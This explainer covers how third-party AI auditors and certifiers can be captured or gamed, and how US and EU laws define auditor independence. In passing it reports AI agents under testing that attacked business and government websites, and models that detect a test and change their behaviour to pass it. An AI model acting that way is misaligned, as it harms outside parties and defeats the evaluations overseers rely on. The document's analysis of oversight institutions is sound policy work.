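# Capture and gaming of third-party audit and certification bodies for AI systems

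## What an AI audit certifies and who relies on it

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the company that develops it, against a stated standard. People who have seen none of the evidence then act on the auditor's report, such as a hospital buying the system, an insurer setting a premium, or a judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads a nonprofit that campaigns for such auditors, counted only a few dozen organisations in the field worldwide.

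Demand for independent evaluation of AI systems grew quickly in 2026, after AI agents undergoing tests attacked business and government websites. Nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement supporting it, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). American states also began to legislate. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists Illinois as the first to require yearly outside audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

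Bogen (2025) warned in *Assessing AI* that people often use "auditing", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) offer workable definitions in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Verification is confirming whether a particular claim is true, such as how much computing power a training run used. Evaluation is measuring or analysing the properties of a system or an organisation. An audit can include both, and it often ends in an attestation, the auditor's signed statement that a claim is true.

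### Who carries out the check

The American National Standards Institute's *1st 2nd 3rd party audits explained* sorts audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. The audit is still first-party if the organisation hires outside consultants, because they work for the organisation's own purposes. A developer that pays a consultancy to review its safety testing has therefore conducted a first-party audit. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit departments independent enough for outsiders to rely on, even when those departments are somewhat separate from the product teams.

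A second-party audit is a customer's check on a supplier. The customer has good reason to want an accurate result, but companies that adopt AI rarely have the information they would need from the developer, as Kalkar and colleagues point out. They can still check how they have configured the service. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* advises customers to have someone independent do this, and not to rely solely on provider audits.

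ANSI defines a third-party audit as one conducted by an independent organisation with no direct relationship to the customer or supplier. AI audits seldom meet that definition, because the evaluator normally signs a contract with the developer. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) instead grades independence on a scale, from lowest to highest: self-review, review by a second team in the same reporting line, audit by a separate organisation that the audited company pays, and audit by someone whom another party appoints and pays and who has enforceable rights of access. Most third-party audits of algorithms today are at the third level, where the audited company pays the auditor. Audits in research papers are often less independent still. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), which reviewed audits of AI systems as integrated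 wholes, found that most had no external, independent auditor.

### What the auditor examines

The word "certified" on a vendor's website can refer to three quite different objects.

In one kind of audit, the auditor gives a particular version of a model questions and tasks and records what it does. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, examined OpenAI's Astra this way before its release. NPR reported that SecureBio ended up with four business days for the work. Such findings quickly go out of date. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading laboratory's releases at about two months, and argue that a finding should cover only the version, use and setting that the auditor examined. A new tool or a looser content filter can change how the same model behaves.

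An audit can also cover a developer's safety practices as a whole. Brundage and colleagues prefer this scope because a company runs many systems at once, and an auditor can be right about the flagship product while the company runs a riskier model internally. The auditor mostly reads the developer's own evidence and arguments. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed a section of a risk report in which the developer Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR criticised the staff survey behind the argument for its small sample and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It concluded that the evidence was inadequate, but agreed that the risk was very low based on other evidence, including its own tests. Whether Anthropic "passed" therefore depends on whether the question is about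 the adequacy of the evidence or the level of risk.

The last is a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation makes decisions about AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known standard for such systems. An auditor checks that the procedures exist and that staff follow them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) argues that early standards of this type either leave "responsible" AI undefined or define it in ways that need not match what governments and the public want. A company could properly hold such a certificate and still release a dangerous model.

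An audit's depth matters as much as its scope. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and state what each level leaves unchecked. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Length of the work | Cost | What a reader still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Most of what the company tells the auditor |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | That the sampled areas resemble the rest, and that nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
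| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | That no evasion technique exists which the designers have never thought of |

In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable. They counted METR's (2025) review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples.

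### The chain of reliance

Up to four parties stand between the developer and the person who reads a certificate, and each accepts something from the one before without verifying it.

The auditor depends on what the developer hands over. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. On a short engagement, the auditor trusts that the model being tested is the one customers will get and that the documents describe what staff really do. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding, so that a developer cannot pass by withholding material.

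A certification body issues the certificate of conformity based on the auditor's file, and it usually supplies the auditor. An accreditation body checks and approves the certification body; the Schwartz Reisman Institute names the ANSI National Accreditation Board, the Standards Council of Canada and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. Accreditors review procedures and a sample of the work without retesting the AI system, and they trust that the rest of the work resembles the sample.

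Governments recognise accreditation bodies, or directly approve auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). They trust the approving body's judgement, and they trust that the standard measures what legislators cared about. The Schwartz Reisman Institute thinks the second kind of trust is often misplaced, because reviewers "won't know what they are looking for" unless governments first state the objectives.

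Desai (2026), the CEO of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" Accreditation bodies oversee the auditors of AI management systems, but for the most part nobody yet oversees those who test the most capable models. Kalkar and colleagues observe that many of the bodies their design calls for, including the one that would approve and oversee IVOs, do not exist or have no mandate to do this work.

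A buyer uses an AI audit certificate to shorten its own investigation, and an insurer uses it to decide whom to cover and at what price. In court, a favourable audit can help a company show that it took reasonable care, so a flawed audit can harm people who never chose to rely on it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Kalkar and colleagues argue that regulators and courts should treat audit findings as evidence and make the decision themselves.

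Under the same proposal, regulators and courts could read the full findings, insurers would get the part relevant to the deployment they cover, and the public would get a structured statement and anonymous aggregate results. These limits are reasonable, since the full file may contain trade secrets. But in *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as a criticism, for a conclusion that rests on unstated private facts. Readers who get only such a conclusion cannot assess the evidence themselves, so they have to decide how much to trust the auditor.

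### Capture, auditor shopping and Sybil attacks

An auditor is captured when its judgement serves the party it audits, or some other interest, instead of those who rely on the audit. Bak-Coleman (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. A founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The father had also been asked to invest in the company. While the founder is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, plus equity. Nobody orders him to write a favourable report, but he decides to do so because he worries that a critical one would lose him the job and any future invitation. Capture may not need a conscious decision either, because shared friends and schools of thought can shape what an expert notices, as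 Kalkar and colleagues stress.

Auditor shopping means seeking out the auditor most likely to pass a system, or publishing only the favourable result of several audits. A developer might ask three evaluators whether its model helps people build biological weapons, and publish only the report that says no after the other two say yes. This can happen even if all three evaluators are honest. The standard precedent comes from finance. Before the 2008 crash, a bank that could not get a top rating for a package of loans from one agency took it to a more compliant competitor, as Scholl recounts in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Even with only one evaluator, a contract can keep an unwelcome report unpublished. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) mentions earlier arrangements under which METR had to submit certain reports to companies for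 approval.

In a Sybil attack, a term from computer networking, one party gains influence by registering many identities that look separate. Suppose a buyer requires passes from two approved IVOs. An investor registers five, with different names and addresses, and the developer picks two of them. The buyer receives two certificates that amount to one opinion, because the same investor controls both IVOs.

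Incompetence is a different fault from capture. An incompetent auditor lacks the skill, time or methods to find out the truth, and would get it wrong for any client. Even scrupulous AI auditors can lack enough time or reliable methods. SecureBio had four days, while a voluntary standard for evaluators describes 20 business days as often necessary, and evaluators told NPR they worry about models that detect a test and change their behaviour to pass it. Making auditors independent would not solve either problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander say of their own scale that a high grade on a badly designed audit provides only "well-attested irrelevance". Incompetence leads auditors to fail good systems as well as pass bad ones, whereas capture skews their errors in favour of whoever has captured them.

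### What independence is worth

Bayes' rule gives the confidence a reader should have after a pass:

P(sound | pass) = P(sound) × P(pass | sound) ÷ P(pass)

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of systems are sound, and that an honest auditor passes 95% of the sound ones and mistakenly passes 20% of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 systems, the auditor passes 760 of the 800 sound ones and 40 of the 200 unsound ones. Since 760 of the 800 systems that pass are sound, a pass raises a reader's confidence that a system is sound from 80% to 95%.

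If a captured auditor passes 90% of unsound systems, the same 760 sound systems still pass, but so do 180 unsound ones. About 81% of the 940 certified systems are then sound, so a certificate gives the reader almost no information about whether a system is sound. A reader who still believes the auditor is honest expects one in 20 certified systems to be unsound, but the actual share is nearly one in five.

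The other cases use the same starting figures. In the shopping case, there are three honest auditors whose mistakes are independent, and the developer shows only a pass. In the incompetence case, the auditor passes 80% of sound systems and 40% of unsound ones.

| Situation | Sound systems that pass | Unsound systems that pass | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One honest auditor | 760 | 40 | 95% |
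| One captured auditor | 760 | 180 | 81% |
| Best of three honest auditors | 800 | 98 | 89% |
| One incompetent auditor | 640 | 80 | 89% |
| Passes from two separate honest auditors | 722 | 8 | 99% |
| Two passes, one honest controller behind both | 760 | 40 | 95% |

A system that passes is 89% likely to be sound whether the fault is developers shopping for an auditor or an incompetent auditor, so this figure can't be used to identify the fault. The failures can, because the incompetent auditor fails 160 sound systems, while a developer who shops around with a sound system almost always gets a pass.

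The 99% depends on the two auditors making unrelated mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that *n* auditors whose misses have correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of auditors is equivalent to more than two independent ones. The researchers derived the formula for AI auditors built on the same underlying model, but it also fits firms that take orders from one owner, where the correlation is 1 and five firms are equivalent to one.

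A reader rarely knows whether a given auditor is captured. If one auditor in four is, and the reader can't tell which, a pass leaves the reader 91% confident, and the honest auditors lose credibility because of the captured ones. Independence also matters more to a doubtful reader. Someone who starts out 50% confident becomes 83% confident after a pass from an honest auditor, but only 51% confident after a pass from a captured one.

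### The order of the work

Anyone designing an audit regime, or deciding how far to trust a certificate, should first check what independence the underlying law or standard requires of the auditor, and what it leaves open. The next step is to check whether the particular auditor depends on its client through money, access, staff or hopes of future work. An auditor can pass that test and still have been chosen by a developer that tried others first. The designer therefore also has to address developers' shopping for auditors, and then decide who assigns and pays the auditor.

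Neutral assignment achieves little if one owner controls half the auditors on the list. The scheme's designer therefore has to check for common control before counting auditors, and set admission conditions under which an owner gains nothing by adding shell companies. This has to come before track records, because an owner with spare shell companies can abandon one with a bad record and continue under another with a clean one. Auditors' scores have to be based on re-checks of finished audits by someone neither the auditor nor the client chose, and auditors whose work fails those re-checks have to be removed. A buyer with a single certificate cannot do most of this, but can ask the issuer who did.

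## What independence American AI audit laws require

American lawmakers broadly agree that AI auditors should be independent, but they set very different conditions for independence. California, Illinois and Connecticut all enacted laws on AI auditors in 2026, and a federal bill is before Congress. Five questions are useful for comparing these measures: who admits auditors to this kind of work, who selects the auditor for a particular audit, who pays it, which ties to the client the law forbids, and who can remove it. The measures differ widely on admission and removal but hardly at all on selection, because the developer chooses its own auditor. The developer normally pays the auditor too.

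### Where the idea of private verifiers came from

The independent verification organisation comes from a proposal for "regulatory markets" in AI. According to Daniel King of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto and Jack Clark of Anthropic made the proposal in April 2023. Under their proposal, a government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, which compete to find the best way of achieving them. Developers have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the government holds the regulators to account. The case for this arrangement, as AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises it, is that officials understand the most advanced systems less well than the companies building them, and that rules fixed in advance can't keep pace with the technology.

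Competition is supposed to make the private regulators do their job well. King argues, correctly, that no developer wants an IVO that is known to be slow or incompetent, or that charges more than its rivals. But a developer may not want a strict IVO either, and competition rewards leniency as readily as speed. The theory therefore depends heavily on the government's willingness to withdraw a licence.

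Fathom, a nonprofit, turned a related proposal by the writer Dean Ball into model legislation and sponsored a California bill, SB 813. The 2025 version would have let the state attorney general designate private certifiers and given developers of certified systems protection against injury claims. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* described Fathom as "an entity with hopes of becoming" one of those certifiers. Fathom therefore had an interest in the bill's rules for admitting certifiers.

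Little of that version survived. By July 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the bill would have created a standards commission under the Business and Consumer Services Agency, with two of its seven seats for AI businesses. The legislature then dropped the commission and gave its work to the Government Operations Agency. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September without the liability shield. AI Frontiers reported that SB 813 had failed, which is true of the shield but not of the bill. The chaptered text, the version the state filed after signature, is the reliable source for the law. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces it, but the summary above it still describes the abandoned commission.

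### What each law or bill covers

California's AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, regulates auditors without requiring any audits. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The bill defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which collects the bill's versions and committee analyses. That definition covers a compliance review but probably not a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, unless a California law makes such testing part of compliance.

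The legislature's analysts noted that California had not yet required independent AI audits, so other laws would have to create demand for the register. Newsom has asked a group of experts about requiring such audits. Jefferson Public Radio reported that the experts were to recommend in November 2026 whether companies building the most powerful systems should have embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit.

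SB 813 creates a higher rank of auditor, the IVO, but hiring one is voluntary as well. The agency designates IVOs for their expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*), but the agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

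Illinois requires audits under SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Developers must hire a third party each year to check that they have published a safety framework, follow it and have made the required disclosures. The auditor does not have to judge the framework's quality. Unlike California, which has a register of auditors but no audit requirement, Illinois has no register.

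The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill numbered H.R. 9925, sets two levels of audit based on developers' combined results over three years. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, must hire a third party once a year to check that it follows its own published framework, much as in Illinois. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development, must also retain a licensed IVO, which judges whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate and reports at least every six months.

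Under the bill, "adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. An auditor weighing these benefits and risks has far more room to favour a client than one checking whether the client followed a written procedure, which is a good reason to have a stricter independence test for IVOs than for compliance auditors. However, the thresholds may miss some developers that need the stricter test, because a company must exceed both the revenue and the spending threshold. King points out that a company that spent well over $10 billion before earning anything would be exempt from the IVO requirement.

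The bill is still a proposal. Members of both parties introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote in September. The bill's predecessor was a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Under that draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a technical office in the Commerce Department, would have licensed the IVOs, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act would give that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

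King writes that the federal bill would override new state laws on third-party auditing of frontier models. Illinois allows a developer to comply through a federal law instead, if the state has designated that law and its audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

Connecticut's law creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). AI Frontiers reports that certification from one of them would help a company in court but not shield it completely, and that Virginia has told a state commission to study the same model.

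In June 2026, Anthropic published its own framework, which the Assembly committee quotes at length. The framework would require developers to engage a qualified evaluator that has no financial interest in them and whose individual reviewers have no major conflicts of interest. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to be licensed, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

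The table applies the five questions to the two California laws, the Illinois law and both levels of the federal bill.

| Law or bill | Who admits | Who selects | Who pays | Ties it forbids | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | State agency, by registration | Client, by default | Client; "reasonable compensation" | Interests likely to impair independence; auditing one's own work; seeking a job with the client during the audit; recent work for the client on the same subject | State agency; accountancy board investigates accountants |
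| California SB 813 | State agency, by designation | Client, by default | Client may, at market rates, whatever the result | Operational or management dependence; client control of conclusions | State agency, under procedures due by 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | Developer | Developer, whatever the result | A financial interest of either party in the other | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Under Secretary of Commerce, by licence | Developer | Normally the developer | Dependence on the AI industry, with details left to regulations | Under Secretary |
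| FRONTIER Act, compliance auditor | Nobody | Developer | Developer, whatever the result | A financial interest of either party in the other | Nobody |

### Admission and removal

The FRONTIER Act would set the hardest entry test, requiring the Under Secretary to find that an applicant is independent of the AI industry as a whole before issuing a licence. This is much stricter than requiring independence from one client. A firm that depends on fees from one developer might be independent of that developer's rival, but it could hardly claim to be independent of the industry.

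The condition could also exclude the people most able to do the work. King expects former engineers from major AI companies to set up IVOs. These engineers may still hold shares in their former employers or hope to return to them. The bill does not settle whether that disqualifies them. It requires the Under Secretary to write rules within 180 days on conflicts of interest, disclosure of funding, and how IVOs must check their own staff and leaders. Those rules will largely determine what "independent" means under the FRONTIER Act.

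Registration under AB 1405 requires much less. An auditor gives the agency its business name and contact details, the California laws it audits under, any accreditations it holds, a description of up to 500 words and an operating procedure. The agency issues a number and publishes the information. The statute does not require the agency to test the auditor's competence or look into its ties first, nor does it require the auditor to name its owners. An earlier version required a procedure detailed enough for a third party to judge whether the auditor met industry standards. The final version instead requires references to the standards the auditor uses and a description of the basis for its claims of accuracy.

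Auditors must display their state registration number in all their advertising. The agency must also state on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but the statute does not require the advertising to include that statement. A hospital comparing two auditors' brochures could easily mistake the registration numbers for state approval.

In Illinois, and at the lower level of the federal bill, no public body approves the auditor. The developer must choose one with "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people who know frontier model safety. The developer therefore initially decides whether its own auditor is qualified.

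A light entry test has some merit, because so few organisations can do this work that a demanding licence might leave developers with nobody to hire. The FRONTIER Act addresses that problem by postponing the duty. A very large developer has until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with capacity to take on work. If no applicant passes, no IVO assessment takes place. Illinois will probably get its audits sooner but know less about the auditors.

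The power to remove auditors comes from the power to admit them. In Illinois, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer that fails to obtain an independent audit, and up to $3 million for a later violation. An audit by a firm with a forbidden financial interest would presumably count as such a failure. But the act doesn't penalize the auditor or provide a way to stop another developer from hiring it the following year.

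California can remove an auditor from its register for any violation of AB 1405, once the agency has given written notice and a reasonable chance to correct or contest the problem. But the agency's investigations begin with a complaint, and the auditor sends its report to the client, not to the state. The client and the auditor's own employees are therefore best placed to notice a bad audit. The client may be content with it, but the law protects employees from retaliation if they report a violation. The agency still has to write the removal procedures for SB 813's IVOs, which must take into account factors listed by the legislature, including misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

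The Under Secretary would have less discretion under the FRONTIER Act, which lists findings that require revocation. One is that a model the IVO verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it identified the failure and recommended adequate corrections that the developer did not make. An IVO that expects such a failure would therefore have a strong reason to put its criticism in writing, even if the client would prefer that it did not. The state laws give auditors no comparable reason.

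### Which ties the laws forbid

AB 1405 has the most detailed rules on ties between auditors and the companies they audit. The bill originally barred an auditor from taking a job with a client within 12 months of completing an audit. In 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee added a ban on auditing a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* described its amendments as further restricting "the revolving door between auditors and auditees". The Senate replaced both bans on 25 August 2026, and both houses passed the new text five days later.

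| Subject | Before 25 August 2026 | Chaptered text |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a job with the client | Forbidden for 12 months after the audit | Forbidden during the audit, as is seeking or negotiating for one |
| Having worked for the client | Forbidden if the client employed the auditor in the past 12 months | Forbidden for individuals who had a material role in the audited subject in the past 12 months |
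| Financial interest in the client | Any, apart from the audit fee | Any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| Auditing one's own work | No rule | Forbidden |
| Removal from the register | No rule | Possible for any violation |

Under the chaptered text, an auditor can begin job talks with the client as soon as the audit ends. The ban on negotiating during the audit prevents an explicit deal, but it can't stop an auditor from writing a favorable report in the hope of a later offer. A 12-month gap weakens that incentive, because the auditor has to spend a year doing something else first. But people who know frontier systems well are scarce, and some would refuse to work as auditors if each audit barred them from jobs at the largest employers in their field for a year.

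Other amendments made the same day tightened some rules and loosened others. Auditors may no longer audit their own work, which stops a consultancy from designing a company's AI controls and then certifying them. The rule on financial interests became broader and vaguer. Previously, a single share in the client would have disqualified an auditor. Now an auditor with a few shares can argue that nobody would reasonably expect them to affect the audit, but a business partnership or a close relationship with the client's managers, which the old wording might not have covered, can also disqualify an auditor. The amendments also removed an explicit ban on knowingly making a material misrepresentation in an audit report. Auditors must instead sign a statement that the audit met the law's requirements.

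The rewrite largely exempts accountants. Licensed accountants and accounting firms must still register, but they meet the law's independence rules if they follow their profession's own standards, including the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. If the agency decides that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the state's Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. Accountants have long worked under independence rules, which may well be stricter in places than those in AB 1405. But a private professional association writes the code and can change it without consulting the legislature. CalMatters lists the Board of Accountancy among the bill's opponents.

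CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill defined an IVO as an auditor without "any financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assesses, so an organisation that failed this test would not have been an IVO. In the chaptered text, the definition mentions only expertise. Independence is now in a list of criteria that the agency must consider, and the ban on dependence no longer includes the word "financial". Instead, the law requires an IVO to ensure that financial relationships do not affect its judgement, and lets it accept payment from the assessed company at market rates.

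Read literally, the earlier wording might have barred any IVO paid by its clients, so the legislature had to change it if it wanted to allow such IVOs. But the final wording would also permit an IVO that earns 90% of its income from one developer, provided that developer pays the going rate and plays no part in running it. A cap on the share of revenue from any one client would have prevented this, and the agency could still add one to its criteria.

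Illinois's only outright prohibition is that a developer may not retain an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consulting contract between the two counts. It has no rule on job offers, past employment or auditing one's own work, and relies on disclosure for those instead. The audit report must name the people involved in the audit, state any conflicts of interest they have, and describe the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts. The act does not expressly require the report to list the audit firm's own conflicts, such as a second contract with the same developer.

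The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state. It may remove trade secrets and material bearing on cybersecurity, public safety, national security or other legal duties, but must give its reasons. Those grounds leave little excuse for redacting an auditor's conflicts of interest, though the audited developer decides what to redact. The federal bill repeats the Illinois wording on financial interests and conflict disclosure almost exactly for its lower level of auditor.

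These rules would treat Bak-Coleman's hypothetical evaluator very differently. He founded the company he is evaluating, and his sister, who holds his old shares, offers him a job there during the evaluation. AB 1405 would probably disqualify him on several grounds. He could not negotiate for the job during the audit. If he had left the company within the past year, he could not audit anything in which he had played a material part. His sister's shares would very likely count as a relationship that impairs his independence. But if he had no such older ties and his sister made the offer only after the report was finished, the chaptered text would not stop him from accepting, although the version before August would have.

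He might well be eligible in Illinois, because he no longer owns the shares and the company has no stake in his organisation. The published report would have to disclose his conflicts, and readers would have to judge how much they matter. To get a federal licence, he would have to show independence from the AI industry. That seems very unlikely given his family ties, but the outcome would depend on regulations that have not been written.

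### Who chooses and pays

Neither California law has a procedure for appointing an auditor, so the company seeking an audit chooses its own auditor. In Illinois and under the federal FRONTIER Act, the developer must "retain" its auditor. King reads the federal wording as allowing a very large developer to hire any licensed IVO. AI Frontiers includes Connecticut's pilot among the schemes in which developers would typically select and pay their certifiers. Developers in that pilot would choose from a list of at most five.

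These texts therefore leave the choice of auditor to the developer more consistently than any other question. They leave payment to the developer almost as consistently, but SB 813, the Illinois act and the lower level of the federal bill forbid making the fee, or its size, depend on the result. AB 1405 has no explicit rule of that kind. It treats "reasonable compensation" as harmless in itself, but a bonus for a favourable report would presumably fail its general test for impaired independence.

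A ban on success fees stops a developer from tying an auditor's pay to the result of the current audit, but the developer can still decline to rehire an auditor whose findings it dislikes. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $1 million a year whatever the report concludes, and both expect the arrangement to last five years. An auditor that reports a serious failure in the first year keeps its $1 million, as the law requires, but risks losing the other $4 million if the developer goes elsewhere. The developer need not threaten to leave, since both sides know that it decides whether to renew.

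Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators already describe this pressure to her, saying, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Her law does not remove the pressure. The critics at AI Frontiers propose to remove it by requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would have their own money at risk when assessing them. Others favour paying evaluators from a pooled fund.

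The developer's choice of auditor does less damage when the developer can't control what happens to the report. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO must send each assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate changes to the final text before the government sees it. The IVO must also describe any limits on its access. Anthropic's June framework would go further in one respect, by having the evaluator publish its own review, including any complaints about the developer's conduct during it. Under AB 1405, the client receives the report and doesn't have to show it to anyone.

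Regulators could tighten several of these rules without new legislation. Under AB 1405, for instance, the Government Operations Agency may adopt further professional standards on independence that registered auditors would have to follow. The agency might use that power to restore a 12-month gap before an auditor takes a job with a client. Accountants who follow their own profession's rules would still be exempt, because the law treats them as meeting all of its independence requirements, including any the agency adds.

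## What independence European and ISO certification requires

European law is stricter than most American laws about who may certify an AI system, but it requires an outside certifier for only a few kinds of system. The main law is the AI Act, in force since August 2024. Most of its duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. Notified bodies, the certifiers that member states designate, assess only some of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

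### When the AI Act requires a notified body

The reason a system counts as high-risk determines who assesses it. *Article 43* of the Act sets out the procedures. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, changed some of them and postponed the dates.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems: remote identification, categorisation, emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
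| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, and their safety components | A notified body, unless the product law lets the manufacturer rely on standards | 2 August 2028 |

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will examine its own procedures and documentation and declare that the system complies, which is a first-party audit. The Commission can require the notified-body procedure for such systems without new legislation, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether enough notified bodies exist. There is no notified-body procedure for general-purpose models, which the Illinois act and the federal FRONTIER Act target.

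Whether a provider of a biometric system needs a notified body depends on "harmonised standards", which are European technical standards for showing compliance with the law. Once these standards exist, a provider that follows them in full can do without a notified body. They are late, which is one reason the legislators gave for the postponement. If they are still missing in December 2027 and the Commission has issued no substitute, every provider of a new biometric system will need a notified body. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority acts as the notified body.

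Under the AI Act, an AI component in a product is high-risk only if the product itself already needs a third-party assessment. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for Germany's accreditation body, criticise this rule in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* because adding AI can make a product more dangerous without changing its legal class. They give the example of custom-made medical software whose errors could kill a patient. Medical device law doesn't require a third party to assess this software, so the AI Act doesn't treat it as high-risk.

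Jacobs and colleagues also found that many product laws let manufacturers choose a procedure in which nobody audits their quality management. The amending regulation, published a week after their article, seems to have closed that gap. For AI in these products, it adds an assessment of the provider's quality management system, followed by periodic audits. BSI, a British standards organisation, said the Commission's proposal would also have stopped notified bodies from reviewing the data used to train and test such systems. BSI certifies products too, so it had an interest in the outcome. The final law kept the data review.

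This scheme no longer covers machinery, and the Commission must add AI requirements to machinery law by August 2028. A European Commission (2025) proposal on medical devices would amend the list of product laws again. The Act also exempts models of a system already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly. In 2029, a private hospital could therefore lawfully buy an AI-enabled scanner that nobody has assessed against the AI Act.

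### The rules for notified bodies

Article 31 of the Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider it assesses, of the provider's competitors, and of any other operator with an economic interest in the system. The rule on competitors addresses the risk that a rival will use a certifier it controls to delay or fail a good product. A body can presumably still earn fees from two competitors, since otherwise it could never have two clients in the same market.

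The body, its senior managers and its assessors must not be directly involved in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI systems, even for companies that aren't clients. They also must not do anything that might conflict with their independent judgement, and the article names consultancy in particular.

Article 31 sets no waiting period before an assessor takes a job with a provider, no cap on the share of income from one client, and no express ban on linking assessors' pay to the outcomes of their assessments. The last omission is surprising because the EU's general 2008 template for product laws forbids paying assessors by the number or outcome of their assessments. A national authority could still object to such pay under the body's general duty to safeguard impartiality.

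Under Article 33, a notified body that gives work to subcontractors or subsidiaries must ensure that they meet the requirements of Article 31, inform the authority, get the provider's agreement and take full responsibility for the work. It must also keep enough expertise in-house to judge the work outsiders do for it. It has to publish the names of its subsidiaries, but Article 33 doesn't require it to publish who owns it or which other certifiers the same owner controls.

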